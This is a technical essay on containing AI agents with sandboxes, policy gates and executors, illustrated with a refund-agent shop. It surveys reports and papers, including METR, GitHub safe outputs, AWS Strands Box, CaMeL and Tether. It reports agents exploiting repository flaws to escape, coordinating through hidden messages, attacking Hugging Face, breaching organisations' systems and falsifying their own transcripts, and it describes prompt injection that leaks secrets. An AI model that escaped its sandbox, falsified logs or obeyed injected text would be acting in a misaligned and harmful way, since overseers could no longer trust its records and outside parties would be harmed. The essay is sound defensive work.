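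The independent evaluator METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They noticed traces of other agents' downloads in the repository and began leaving messages for one another there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the benchmark's scoring program worked.

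Agents could leave the messages using only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and METR understands that the repository was not explicitly designed to isolate its users. To reach the internet, however, agents had to exploit vulnerabilities. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) reports two previously unknown flaws in the repository software. One let agents use the repository's own internet connection, and the other let them turn read-only access into administrator access. Repairing both flaws would have closed this route to the internet, but the agents could still have coordinated. To prevent coordination too, OpenAI would have needed a separate repository for each agent or one that isolates its users.

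METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted.

GitLab recommends that anyone running a similar service block functions that a download client never uses, such as administration, and restrict the service's outgoing connections to the package sources it needs. It also recommends monitoring the service's traffic, which is normally so repetitive that an attack would stand out. If untrusted code can reach an internal service, GitLab advises protecting that service as though it were on the open internet.

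Most companies do not run cyberattack tests with reduced safeguards, and Karliner cautions that the OpenAI evaluation did not represent a typical business deployment. GitLab replies that any program confined by an allowlist is in the same structural position. But InfoQ (2026) points out that an agent, unlike other programs, can reason about how to exploit an approved service, so it may find a path that nobody intended. For the shop, the approved service is the gate. It should accept only refund requests from the sandbox, and employees should change its policy through a separate address that the agent cannot reach.

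### When the sandbox is missing

Some sandboxes fail because they never start. GitLab's starts only if the job's software includes the sandbox program, the job runs on a suitable machine, and the job has permission to create the isolated environment. If any of these conditions isn't met, GitLab says, the job still runs without protection and logs a warning. The job may well succeed, so people have little reason to read the log.

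Since version 19.6, administrators have been able to make such jobs fail instead. This setting works by detecting the sandbox program in the job's environment, but a project that supplies its own environment also determines where that program comes from. GitLab therefore does not guarantee complete isolation for those projects.

Other products have similar gaps. On Linux, Zed may run a command unconfined, with a warning, if Bubblewrap is unavailable. On Windows, Claude Code has a sandbox only when run inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem, whereas Codex has one made for Windows. Codex has separate settings for network access and the allowlist, so a user who turns on network access but forgets the allowlist gives the agent's commands unrestricted internet access.

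Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models being tested had reached the internet from or through another company's test environment and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, according to Anthropic's September assessment. A model that believes its targets are simulated has less reason to hold back, so the false description may have made the missing network boundary more dangerous.

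The same assessment revealed a fourth case. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and that a wider search of 481 million found no others. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. A correctly configured sandbox could have prevented the earlier incidents. In the British test, the testers would instead have needed to limit what the model could do with its internet access.

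The basic remedy is to stop the job if the sandbox does not start. Operators should also test the boundary from the inside by attempting a connection or a write that the sandbox should block. GitLab describes a test job that prints evidence of what it could reach, and Codex includes a command that runs any program under the agent's limits. Karliner advises repeating such tests whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change significantly. A connection test in the misconfigured environment before the evaluation would have shown that the internet was reachable.

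### The parts a vendor builds itself

Anthropic reports that the mature components in its products have been dependable, including the hypervisor and gVisor, which shields the host's kernel from code in a container. The proxy that failed and let Cowork's files out was one Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic concludes that the software a company builds for itself is often its weakest layer, because attackers have had years to test the standard components and their makers have had years to fix them.

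The advice is sensible, but the Cowork case is weak evidence for it. The proxy worked as Anthropic had designed it, and a mature proxy with the same allowlist would also have let the upload through. The OpenAI incident is evidence against it, because the package repository there, Artifactory, was an established product. However, Artifactory was built to distribute software, not to contain hostile users. A company choosing a component should therefore ask what attacks it has withstood, as well as how long it has existed.

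Even with good components, a vendor has to write the code that translates a user's choice into rules. A folder can contain a link to somewhere else on the disk, much like the 614 special folders in the Claude Code accident. If the sandbox approves the link's location without checking where it leads, the agent can get out of the folder. Anthropic's remedy is to follow every link first and check the final location. Zed does something similar on Linux by holding on to the exact file or folder the user approved. For files on a Windows drive, it cannot guarantee that the approved item stays the same. Its developers tried to exploit this gap and could not, but they still warn users about it.

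A vendor can reduce this work by sharing code. Anthropic has published the software behind Claude Code's sandbox, so outsiders can inspect it. GitLab uses the same software for its agent jobs. A flaw in it would affect both companies, but more people have a reason to look for one.

### What security staff can no longer see

Many companies install monitoring software on employees' computers to detect break-ins. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, the businesses' security teams asked why this software could not monitor Claude's activity. The virtual machine that isolates Claude's code from the rest of the computer also keeps the monitoring software out, so everything Claude does there appears as a single opaque process.

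Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. A company can also watch the points where traffic leaves the sandbox, as GitLab recommends for package repositories. In the shop, the gate could alert an employee if an agent that normally requests five refunds an hour requested fifty.

Logs are useful only if the agent cannot alter them. METR found that the agents at OpenAI had researched ways to edit or falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had solved their tasks. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. A program outside the sandbox should therefore record what the agent does and store the record where the agent cannot write.

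Someone also has to act on the monitoring results. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's technical report, that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

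## Carrying a write out of the sandbox through fixed code

To do more than write drafts, a sandboxed agent needs a way to get its requests out of the sandbox. The gate and the executor provide one, but they protect the shop only if every step meets certain conditions.

### From request to result

The agent first sends a typed request, which is a tool call with named fields that each accept one kind of value. In a refund request, for example, the amount field might accept only a whole number of cents. The gate must treat these fields as data and never run them as commands, or anyone who can influence the text could act with the executor's authority. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft on how agents may change code repositories, requires the software to pass on only fields declared in advance. Some details must come from a trusted step instead of the agent,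 such as which version of the code a change applies to.

The gate checks the request's form, compares it with the policy and applies any limits on number or amount. It must finish these checks before the executor acts, and refuse the request if any check cannot be completed. A limit that covers several requests also needs a count that the agent cannot reset. For example, if the shop allows five refunds an hour, the gate must keep the count itself.

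The executor then performs the allowed request with its own credential. The agent's code must not be able to obtain that credential, whether through files, environment variables or error messages. The credential should permit no more than the policy does. The executor must also carry out exactly the request that the gate checked, and only once.

The agent then receives a result or a refusal. This reply must not contain secrets. A raw reply can also carry injected text, for example if the payment company's error message repeats a note the customer wrote, so a fixed message is safer. GitHub requires each validation error to include a code, a readable explanation and, for a badly formed request, the name of the faulty field. That is usually enough for an agent to correct a mistake.

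Each component should also log what it did, where the agent can't reach the log. In the system described in GitHub's *Under the hood*, a firewall records network destinations, a proxy records requests to the language model, and a gateway records tool calls. GitHub also monitors some sensitive actions inside the agent's container, such as reading environment variables, but the agent's code runs there too, so the records from outside are safer evidence. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI's security team reviews agent activity with the help of an AI triage agent, and the logs can feed into a company's central security logging system.

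### One pull request on GitHub

GitHub Agentic Workflows uses all these steps. It runs agents on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a code repository. By default, everything in an Actions job can access the same secrets and connect to any address. GitHub considers this useful for fixed scripts but dangerous for agents, which it assumes will try to read and write things they shouldn't and misuse the channels they have.

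Suppose a project's maintainer wants an agent to correct the documentation every night by opening a pull request, a set of proposed changes that people can review before merging them into the main code. The maintainer writes a workflow file that permits one pull request per run and lists the files the pull request may change. Before anything runs, a compiler turns the workflow file into separate jobs with fixed permissions. It also stores a hash, a fingerprint of the settings, so that a later step can detect tampering.

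The agent starts in a container where it can freely edit its own copy of the documentation, but its token can only read from GitHub. After making its corrections, the agent calls the create_pull_request tool with a title and a description. A small server in a neighboring container checks the form of the request and adds it to a file. The server then replies "success", so the agent may report that it has opened a pull request, although none exists yet and later checks may still reject the request.

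After the agent exits, its job scans the output files for secrets and masks any it finds before uploading the files. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this step looks for exact copies of the workflow's secrets, so it would miss a key that the agent had encoded or split in two. Scanning for typical patterns also misses unfamiliar formats, according to the specification. GitHub also tries to keep secrets out of the agent's container, which is the stronger protection.

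A separate detection job then has a language model check the requests and code changes for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. If the model reports a threat, the workflow fails and GitHub writes nothing. This check is not deterministic, and it can block good work or miss a threat. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misled the agent could mislead the detector too. But the detector has no write permission, and requests it approves must still pass the fixed checks that follow. Maintainers can add conventional security scanners to the same job.

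A job with write permission starts only then. It downloads the file of requests and runs the remaining checks in a set order. It counts the requests of each type, cleans their text, removes links to unapproved sites, confirms that the target repository is allowed and resolves references to other new items. A request that fails any of these checks never reaches GitHub's interface.

If the limit is three pull requests and the agent asks for four, the job rejects all four, because carrying out only some of them could leave the repository in an inconsistent state. One surplus request can therefore waste a whole night's work. Each type of request has its own limit. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists default limits of one new pull request, three added labels and ten review comments on code, with no limit on code-scanning alerts. A misled agent could reach the maximum for every type that the maintainer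 has enabled.

The job cleans the text because both people and other programs will read the pull request. It removes invisible characters and hidden comments, disables commands that might trigger other bots, and stops the text from notifying people who are not on an approved list. It filters web links by site only if the maintainer has supplied a list of sites. That list is empty by default, so links to any site get through. Repositories, however, are restricted by default, and the agent's requests can affect only the workflow's own repository unless the maintainer names others.

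The job then puts the agent's changes on a new branch and opens the pull request, by default as a draft. It adds random characters to the branch's name to keep it distinct from existing branches. A footer links the pull request to the run that produced it, so a reviewer can trace the origin of anything odd. In this workflow, a person still has to merge the changes. GitHub acknowledges that an agent can produce plausible but unsuitable content while staying within its limits, and suggests monitoring and periodic review. A maintainer testing a workflow can turn on a staged mode, in which the job shows what it would create without creating it.

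### Checking each call while the agent runs

On GitHub, nothing changes until the agent has stopped. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built systems that check each call while the agent waits for the answer.

Brooker describes a cloud design in which the agent runs in AgentCore Runtime and gets its tools through AgentCore Gateway. The runtime blocks network packets to any destination except the gateway. AWS customers choose the agent's tools at the gateway and set a policy on their use, written in the Cedar policy language or in plain English. Brooker's sample policy permits a refund only if the caller is the account "refund-agent" and the amount is below 500. The rule does not depend on the order, so by itself it would allow a refund of 499 for a kettle that cost 40.

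Strands Box, which AWS released in October 2026, applies the same idea to agents on a developer's own computer. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, it is a developer preview that runs only on Macs with Apple's own chips. The operating system confines the agent, and everything the agent does passes through one of four checkpoints: an interpreter that runs shell commands, another that runs Python code, a broker for MCP servers, and a gateway for network traffic. Brooker, who also wrote AWS's account of this design, explains that the sandbox is meant to leave the agent no way out except through the policy checks.

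All four checkpoints use the same policy engine, which denies anything that no rule permits. They also write to a shared history, so a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier with a different tool. For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script to read it. An ordinary sandbox can block the file or the connection, but it cannot block the connection only after the agent has read the file. In an AWS demonstration, an agent handling an outage may post to the messaging service Slack up to three times in ten minutes. The fourth attempt returns an error that identifies the rule, so the agent can wait and try again.

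AWS's Trusted Remote Execution, or Rex, checks an agent's operations on the machine they would affect. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) explains that the agent writes a script in a small language with no built-in access to files or networks. For each operation, the script has to call Rex's library, which passes the operation to the operating system only if a Cedar policy allows it. If the policy denies it, the script gets an error that the agent can read. The owner of a server can therefore let an agent read logs and restart services without reviewing each script, which the agent may have only just written. The check also doesn't depend on how the agent's own machine is set up, provided the agent has no other login to the server.

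### Keeping the real key outside

Many programs won't start without a key for the service they use. Strands Box gives them a placeholder that is useless anywhere else. When a program sends a request containing the placeholder, the network gateway replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. For requests to AWS's own services, the gateway adds a cryptographic signature instead. An agent that prints all its environment variables sees only placeholders for these keys. In Anthropic's February exercise, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials, which would have been useless to the recipient if the file had contained placeholders.

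For this to work, the gateway must insert each key only into requests to the service it belongs to. Otherwise an attacker could send a request to their own server and receive the real key. Because programs normally encrypt such requests, the gateway also has to decrypt the traffic before it can insert the key, which makes it more complicated than a gateway that only checks destinations.

Placeholders keep a credential from being stolen but don't stop an agent from misusing it. GitHub uses a similar proxy to keep the language model's access token away from the agent, and warns that this proxy does not check which program in the agent's container is calling it. Any code running there can use the model through the proxy without seeing the token. In the shop, an agent with a placeholder for the payment key could still issue any refund the key permits, unless the gateway also applies a rule about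 refunds.

OpenAI separates credentials from the agent's code by keeping the agent's main loop outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API*, the company runs the loop itself, sends individual tool calls to a sandbox and receives the results. Customers can host the computers that do the work. According to AI News' *OpenAI Agents SDK improves governance sandbox execution*, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents also keeps credentials out of the environment that runs model-written code, so a malicious command there can't steal the main keys.

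OpenAI extends this to the long-running agents it uses internally. It combines trusted control-plane services with Codex's sandbox, auto-review, a separate identity for agents, and monitoring. A control plane is the part of a system that directs the machines doing the work. It is a natural place for a gate and an executor because the agent's code can't alter it.

A trusted control plane can still do harm on the agent's behalf, for example if it holds the key to a mail service and sends whatever the model writes without checking it. Auto-review adds a check, but a second model makes the decision, so the same request could get different answers. To guarantee deterministic escalation, the control plane would also need fixed rules for the actions that matter most.

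### Buffering compared with inline checks

GitHub holds writes in a buffer until the agent has finished, whereas the AWS systems check them inline, as the agent makes each call.

| | GitHub safe outputs | AgentCore Gateway | Strands Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | A container in a GitHub Actions job | AWS's cloud | The user's Mac |
| When the gate decides | Mostly after the agent exits | At each tool call | At each command, tool call or connection |
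| What the agent gets back | "Success" once the request is on file | The tool's result, or a refusal | The result, or a refusal that names the rule |
| What the gate can examine | All the requests and the full code change | The caller, the tool and the arguments | The action and the recorded history |
| What closes other routes | A read-only token and a firewall | The runtime's network rules | The operating system's sandbox |

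Buffering delays every write. If an agent asks to open a pull request in the third minute of a 40-minute run, nothing appears until the run has ended, the detection model has checked the output and the write job has started. Inline checking adds a smaller delay to each call. GitHub's specification deliberately sets no performance targets. The wait hardly matters for documentation fixes that run overnight. It matters more to a customer in a live chat, because an agent with buffered writes could only tell the customer that it has requested a refund.

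The larger difference appears when one step depends on the result of another. GitHub handles this by letting the agent give a temporary ID to an item that does not exist yet. An agent can request an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks), give it a temporary ID, and use that ID in a second request that attaches a smaller task to the issue. The write job later replaces the temporary ID with the issue's real number, and it rejects an ID that refers to two different items.

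Temporary IDs work because the agent does not need to know the actual number, but they don't help if the agent has to see a write's result before it can continue. An agent might, for instance, open a pull request, wait for the project's automated tests and fix any failures. With buffering, the fixes have to wait for another run. An inline gate can return each result immediately, and its rules can refer to earlier results. One of Brooker's examples for Strands Box lets an agent push code only after the tests pass.

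GitHub's write job runs after the agent has exited, so the agent cannot correct a request that the job rejects. GitHub therefore runs some checks while the agent is still running. If a comment has more than 65,536 characters, 10 mentions or 50 links, the agent gets an error and can shorten it. Inline refusals like this help an agent that has made an honest mistake, but a misled or overly persistent agent can use them to try variations until one gets through. An inline gate should therefore count refusals as well as successes and stop an agent that is refused too often.

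Buffered requests are easier to inspect than requests checked inline. A reviewer can see all of them alongside the complete code change, and a slow scanner can examine them without holding up the agent. GitHub's detection model receives only the stored requests and code change, not the repository's current state, so it may miss conflicts with changes made in the meantime. An inline gate must allow or block each call before the next one arrives. Strands Box can use its history to recognize a harmful sequence, but by then the earlier steps may have taken effect.

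Even with buffering, a run can end with only some of its writes made, because one invalid request on GitHub does not stop the others, except where the count limits apply.

Inline checks suit the refund agent because it needs to tell the customer what happened and each refund doesn't depend on the others. If the shop had an agent that revised hundreds of prices overnight, buffering would be better, since a misplaced decimal point is easier to spot in a full list than in a single price.

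### Ways around the gate

Checking writes as they leave the sandbox doesn't protect a system if the agent can make them by another route. Arcjet's *AI agent security* gives an example from Eve, a framework for building agents. Eve's sandbox confines code that the model writes, but tools that a developer has built or connected run in the application itself, with all its secrets and unrestricted network access. The sandbox therefore has no effect on a tool that sends email or opens a pull request. Arcjet sells security products for such applications, but the point does not depend on its product.

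The same can happen on GitHub if a maintainer connects an MCP server that can write to another service. The write would happen while the agent is still running and would never enter the buffer. GitHub's tool filters can prevent this by exposing only the server's read operations, but the maintainer has to configure them.

Strands Box has an exit of this kind by design. A user can grant the agent direct access to certain files, with limits enforced by the operating system. Reads and writes to those files don't reach the policy engine or its history. If the user grants direct access to the folder with customer data, a rule that blocks web requests after the agent reads customer data will never take effect. For the rule to work, the user must withhold direct access to that folder, so that the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

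Memory that persists between runs can also carry influence past a gate. An agent that has read text from strangers might save false data that a later run relies on, even if that run handles only trusted text. GitHub sorts runs into four levels of trust and gives each level its own storage. A less trusted run can read what a more trusted one has saved, but not the reverse. GitHub notes that someone who controls the machine that runs the jobs could still tamper with the stored files.

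AWS Greenlight looks for unwanted routes before an agent starts work. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that the service became available in preview in December. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents and logs, and people approve them. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic, to find rules that conflict with each other and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. It can also show which past calls a proposed rule would have blocked. It deploys the approved rules to AgentCore Gateway or Strands Box. Its proofs depend on the facts and assumptions it is given, so they can't rule out a connection that nobody has described to the service.

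### Executors with too much authority

If the executor's credential permits more than the policy does, a flaw in the gate can let the agent take actions the policy forbids. In the shop, an executor that only pays refunds should not hold the owner's login, even if the gate accepts only refund requests.

GitHub tries to give each write job only the permissions it needs. A job that creates issues can write issues but not pull requests, and a maintainer can assign a separate token to each type of operation. If the agent's changes go to a copy of the repository, the maintainer can assign one credential for writing to the copy and another for managing the pull request in the original.

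A job's access can only be as narrow as the permissions the platform offers. To open a pull request, the job needs permission to write to the repository's contents, because it has to create a branch. That permission covers much more than one new branch, so GitHub also recommends protection rules for important branches, which the repository enforces regardless of who holds the token. The job also needs permission to write issues because, by GitHub's default, it opens an issue if it fails to create a pull request. A maintainer who doesn't need this fallback can turn it off and drop the permission.

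Even an executor with narrow permissions can act on the wrong thing if the agent chooses the target. By default, GitHub posts the agent's comments on the issue or pull request that started the workflow and ignores any other number the agent supplies. The agent can choose where to comment only if the maintainer has explicitly allowed it. The shop's executor needs the same kind of protection against becoming a confused deputy.

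### Misread requests and the code to trust

The gate and the executor have to interpret a request in the same way. The same file name can be written in several forms. If the gate recognizes a protected file's name in only one form but the executor accepts others, the agent can change that file. GitHub therefore requires the software to convert file paths to a standard form before comparing them. In the shop, a similar bug could arise if the gate read an amount as cents and the executor read it as dollars.

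The executor can also pick up instructions from places other than the request. GitHub lists the threat of a process that holds a GitHub token and runs Git in folders where the agent can write. Git reads some of its settings from the folder it runs in, so the agent could influence a program with more authority than the agent has. GitHub restricts which folders the process uses and which settings it trusts, and prefers a list of repositories that the compiler has fixed in advance. GitHub acknowledges that gaps remain.

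The same entry contradicts other parts of the specification. It describes the server that records requests as holding the token and later pushing code, but the architecture diagram shows that server with no access to GitHub, and one of the rules confines write credentials to the later jobs. Anyone relying on the separation should check which processes hold a token in their installation. GitHub has a script that scans compiled workflows for write permissions in the agent's job, but this wouldn't catch every way a token could reach the agent.

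All of this code belongs to the trusted computing base. On GitHub, that includes the virtual machine, the operating system kernel, the container software, the firewall, two other privileged containers, the compiler and the write jobs. A simple sandbox requires much less trusted code, but it can't control how an agent uses a tool the agent is allowed to reach.

Brooker told users, in a statement quoted by Help Net Security, that Strands Box has more code to trust than the alternatives, including complex parts such as interpreters and the software that intercepts network traffic. AWS wrote these parts in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, and tested them with large numbers of unexpected inputs, among other methods. Brooker still warns that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and that a bug here could let an agent bypass the policy.

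The interpreters need particular care because they process whatever code the agent produces, including code that an attacker may have influenced, while the gateway next to them holds live credentials. GitHub's write job also reads hostile input, but it starts only after the agent has stopped, so an attacker who finds a bug there has to exploit it with a file prepared in advance and can't adjust the attack as it unfolds.

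## What a fixed rule can and cannot decide

The gate gives answers only as good as the policy behind them. A policy is a function with three inputs and one of three outputs:

decision = P(request, state, history), where the decision is allow, deny or ask

The request is what the agent submits, such as a $40 refund on a particular order. The state is what the shop's records contain at that moment, including the order's price. The history is the sequence of earlier requests and actions. "Ask" sends the request to a person.

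The function doesn't take the agent's reasons, or the text the agent has read, as input. An injected order from "the manager" can therefore change what the agent requests, but not how the gate answers a given request, state and history. This holds only if the agent cannot supply the state. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that takes its facts from tool results and from what the user says, never from the model's claims. The shop has to be stricter, because its user is the customer, who might lie about what the kettle cost.

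Language models give no such guarantee. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) compared a command-checking gate with three models reached through a third-party service. Of 99 commands that the gate denies, the models chose to run between 4% and 52.5% immediately. Some of their answers changed when Jing rewrote the same cases for a different operating system. Jing could not confirm which models had answered, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular model.

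Determinism doesn't make a rule correct. If a programmer types 5,000 instead of 500 as the refund limit, the gate will allow a refund of $4,999 every time. *NOMOS* warns that a gate without judgment carries out a policy's defects exactly as written. But such an error is repeatable, so a test can find it and a correction will last.

### The refund limit in numbers

A Cedar rule specifies who may perform which operation on which resource, and under what conditions. Brooker's sample rule keeps each refund below $500 but does not limit the number of refunds.

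Suppose the shop has $200,000 in its account when it adopts this rule, and the payment company does not compare refunds with the original payments. A misled agent could issue 200 refunds of $499, costing the shop $99,800, and then issue 200 more, all without breaking the rule.

Brooker also describes a better rule in prose: a refund may not exceed the purchase price, and each order can be refunded only once. The shop needs both parts, because with only the price limit, the agent could refund the same $40 kettle until the money ran out. If the rule only limited each order to one refund, the agent could pay $499 on each of the shop's 2,000 eligible orders. Together, the two parts limit the loss to the $80,000 customers paid for those orders, and a daily cap on total refunds slows that loss.

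| Policy | Most a misled agent could pay out |
|---|---|
| Each refund below $500 | The whole $200,000 |
| Also no more than the purchase price | The whole $200,000, by refunding the same orders repeatedly |
| Also one refund per order | $80,000 |
| Also $1,000 a day in total | $1,000 a day, so 80 days to reach $80,000 |

The same reasoning gives a general limit for any period:

total harm ≤ n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + … + nₖhₖ

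Here k is the number of operation types that the policy permits, nᵢ is how many times the agent may perform type i in the period, and hᵢ is the worst harm from performing it once. Suppose the policy allows 20 refunds a day on products costing up to $150, and 10 replacement shipments worth up to $60 each. The agent can then cost the shop at most 20 × $150 + 10 × $60 = $3,600 a day. The $1,000 limit on refunds reduces this to $1,600. The calculation has to use the price of the most expensive product, not the average price, because an attacker would choose the most expensive product.

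The limit holds whatever the agent reads, though the whole $1,000 could still go to customers whose kettles are fine.

### Actions with no fixed worst case

To use the formula, the shop needs a figure for the worst harm each operation can do, and it has one for a refund but not for a pull request. A one-line change can correct a spelling mistake or open a security hole, and the damage comes only after someone merges the change and other people run the code. An email can persuade an employee to make a payment that the agent had no permission to make. If the policy allows only one pull request a day, reviewers have less to read, but the harm from that one is still unknown.

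A rule that checks only where content is sent can still let secrets out. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a coding agent whose tasks included uploading a status report to an approved service. The agent ran in a sandbox with no network access, and a program outside the sandbox delivered the requests that a rule approved. Injected instructions told the agent to include a secret in the report. When the rule checked only the destination, the program delivered the secrets along with the reports. Without the delivery program, no secrets got out, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another.

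Singh and Srinivasa then added a content check that refused any upload containing a complete line from a sensitive file. All the harmless uploads still got through, but so did some slightly altered secrets. A stricter rule accepted only text that exactly matched an approved report. It stopped the attack in both trials, but it also refused the harmless report both times because the formatting differed. When the rule standardized the formatting first, it accepted the harmless report and still stopped the attack. These were small tests with one model. Such a rule also requires someone to know in advance what the report should contain, which is easier for a status report than for a reply to a customer.

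The shop could make its emails more predictable by having the agent choose among fixed replies, with blanks for the order number and the amount. But it would lose some of the flexibility it wanted from an agent.

### Harm from combined actions

The formula also assumes that operations do no more harm together than separately. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. A developer asks an agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. Both requests are reasonable, but the file contains a private key, which the agent publishes too. The researchers saw Claude 4.5 Haiku do this.

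An attacker can also cause such a sequence. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one planted instruction can lead an agent through a series of individually ordinary calls. A rule applied to each call separately gives no grounds for blocking any of them.

Adam and colleagues built a prototype whose policy can change during a session. A program analyzes each tool's code and lists its effects, such as writing files or opening network connections. This reveals effects that the tool's description omits, such as sending usage statistics to an outside server when the tool writes a file. The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each effect, with limits that can differ from call to call. Once the session includes a file containing a key, the prototype can run the publishing step without network access. It can also hide only that file so the rest of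 the project still gets published.

The prototype made the right decision in all six test cases, which consisted of a harmless and a harmful version of each of three scenarios. A single fixed sandbox around all the tools was right in three cases, and the code analysis alone was right in five. Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the test assumed that a suitable policy already existed.

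Refusing the last call in a series can also leave the job half done, as Adam and colleagues note. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by having the agent write each action as a short program, which can use only the tools the surrounding code makes available. A compiler checks the whole program first, and if any line fails, none of it runs. On a benchmark of research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the programs, and the agent could use the error messages to try again.

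### Rules about earlier events

*LEANGUARD* (2026) has three operators for rules about past events. PREVIOUS refers to the last relevant event, ONCE to something that happened at any earlier time, and SINCE to a condition that has held continuously from some event onward. The shop could require that the previous event was a lookup of the same order, that an employee has inspected the returned kettle at some point, and that the customer's bank details have not changed since the last login.

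*LEANGUARD* uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that its program applies a rule exactly as the rule's mathematical definition requires for every possible history. The proof rules out bugs in how the program evaluates a rule, but it does not show that the rule demands the right inspection.

Rules about events become awkward when an agent can reach the same result in many ways. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes an agent that uploads a status report, copies a confidential list of servers into it, and uploads it again. The gate should allow the first upload and refuse the second, although the commands are identical. Cedar by itself keeps no record of earlier requests. A system that records events, as Strands Box does, can look for a copy followed by an upload. But if the agent first copies the list through two temporary files, the rule has to describe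 a longer sequence.

Google DeepMind's Tether instead attaches a label to each file. Copies of a sensitive file, and copies of those copies, are also sensitive, so one rule against uploading sensitive files covers them all. To learn what a command does, Tether runs it on a disposable layer over the file system, records its calls to the operating system and holds back its network requests. It makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows all of them.

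Tether cannot follow data inside a program, so it treats anything the program writes as possibly coming from anything it has already read, which causes some false alarms. In November 2026, Sistla and colleagues reported that Tether blocked every attack within its scope on two sets of coding tasks, and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. The scope excludes attacks that depend only on the meaning of what the agent writes and break no data-flow rule. It also excludes systems that Tether does not trace, such as databases, though Tether can block all access to them.

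### Where the data came from

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, also tracks data, and it keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a name or an address. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, policy functions check the call, its arguments and these records.

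For the refund agent, the trusted request would be the shop's own instructions. The plan might look up the order, use the quarantined model to check whether the complaint describes damage, and refund the purchase price if it answers yes. A dishonest customer could still get a yes, but could not add a second refund to the plan or change who receives the money.

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers' instructions appear in the data the agent reads. Singh and Srinivasa cite CaMeL's original result, in which it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without defenses.

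*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of CaMeL with five newer models in systems where several agents share the work. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL, so these attacks no longer reveal much about the strongest models.

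In every attack that still succeeded, one agent included untrusted text in its instructions to another, and the second agent's privileged model treated that text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped these attacks by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

They ran CaMeL without any security policies, so their figures cover only the separation of planning from untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL with its policy checks turned off let through 138 of 141 attacks in one category with one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. FORGE, a system from February 2026, had a milder version of the same trade-off. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that two policies based on the flow or origin of data brought attack success on AgentDojo below 1%, but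 also reduced the number of tasks completed.

Such rules have nothing to enforce when, for example, a user tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, because whoever wrote the file then effectively has the user's authority. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems failed on mostly the same few cases, including one where a document told the agent to make a payment, and treats these failures as a limit of the whole approach.

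CaMeL's policies check each call as the agent makes it. Nikolaou and colleagues add rules about the whole plan, and a program checks the plan against them before any of it runs. In one example, a security team's agents may not disconnect a computer without approval. If a long plan lacked the approval step, CaMeL alone would catch this only after the rest of the work was done. The whole-plan rules can also require that something eventually happens, for example that every ticket the agent opens gets closed. A gate that only refuses requests can't enforce this, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of the gate's rules.

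Progent is simpler than CaMeL because it checks only the tool's name and arguments. In the example in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the agent may send messages only to Alice, but they can contain any text. Progent doesn't track where that text came from, so it would let the agent send Alice an attacker's text.

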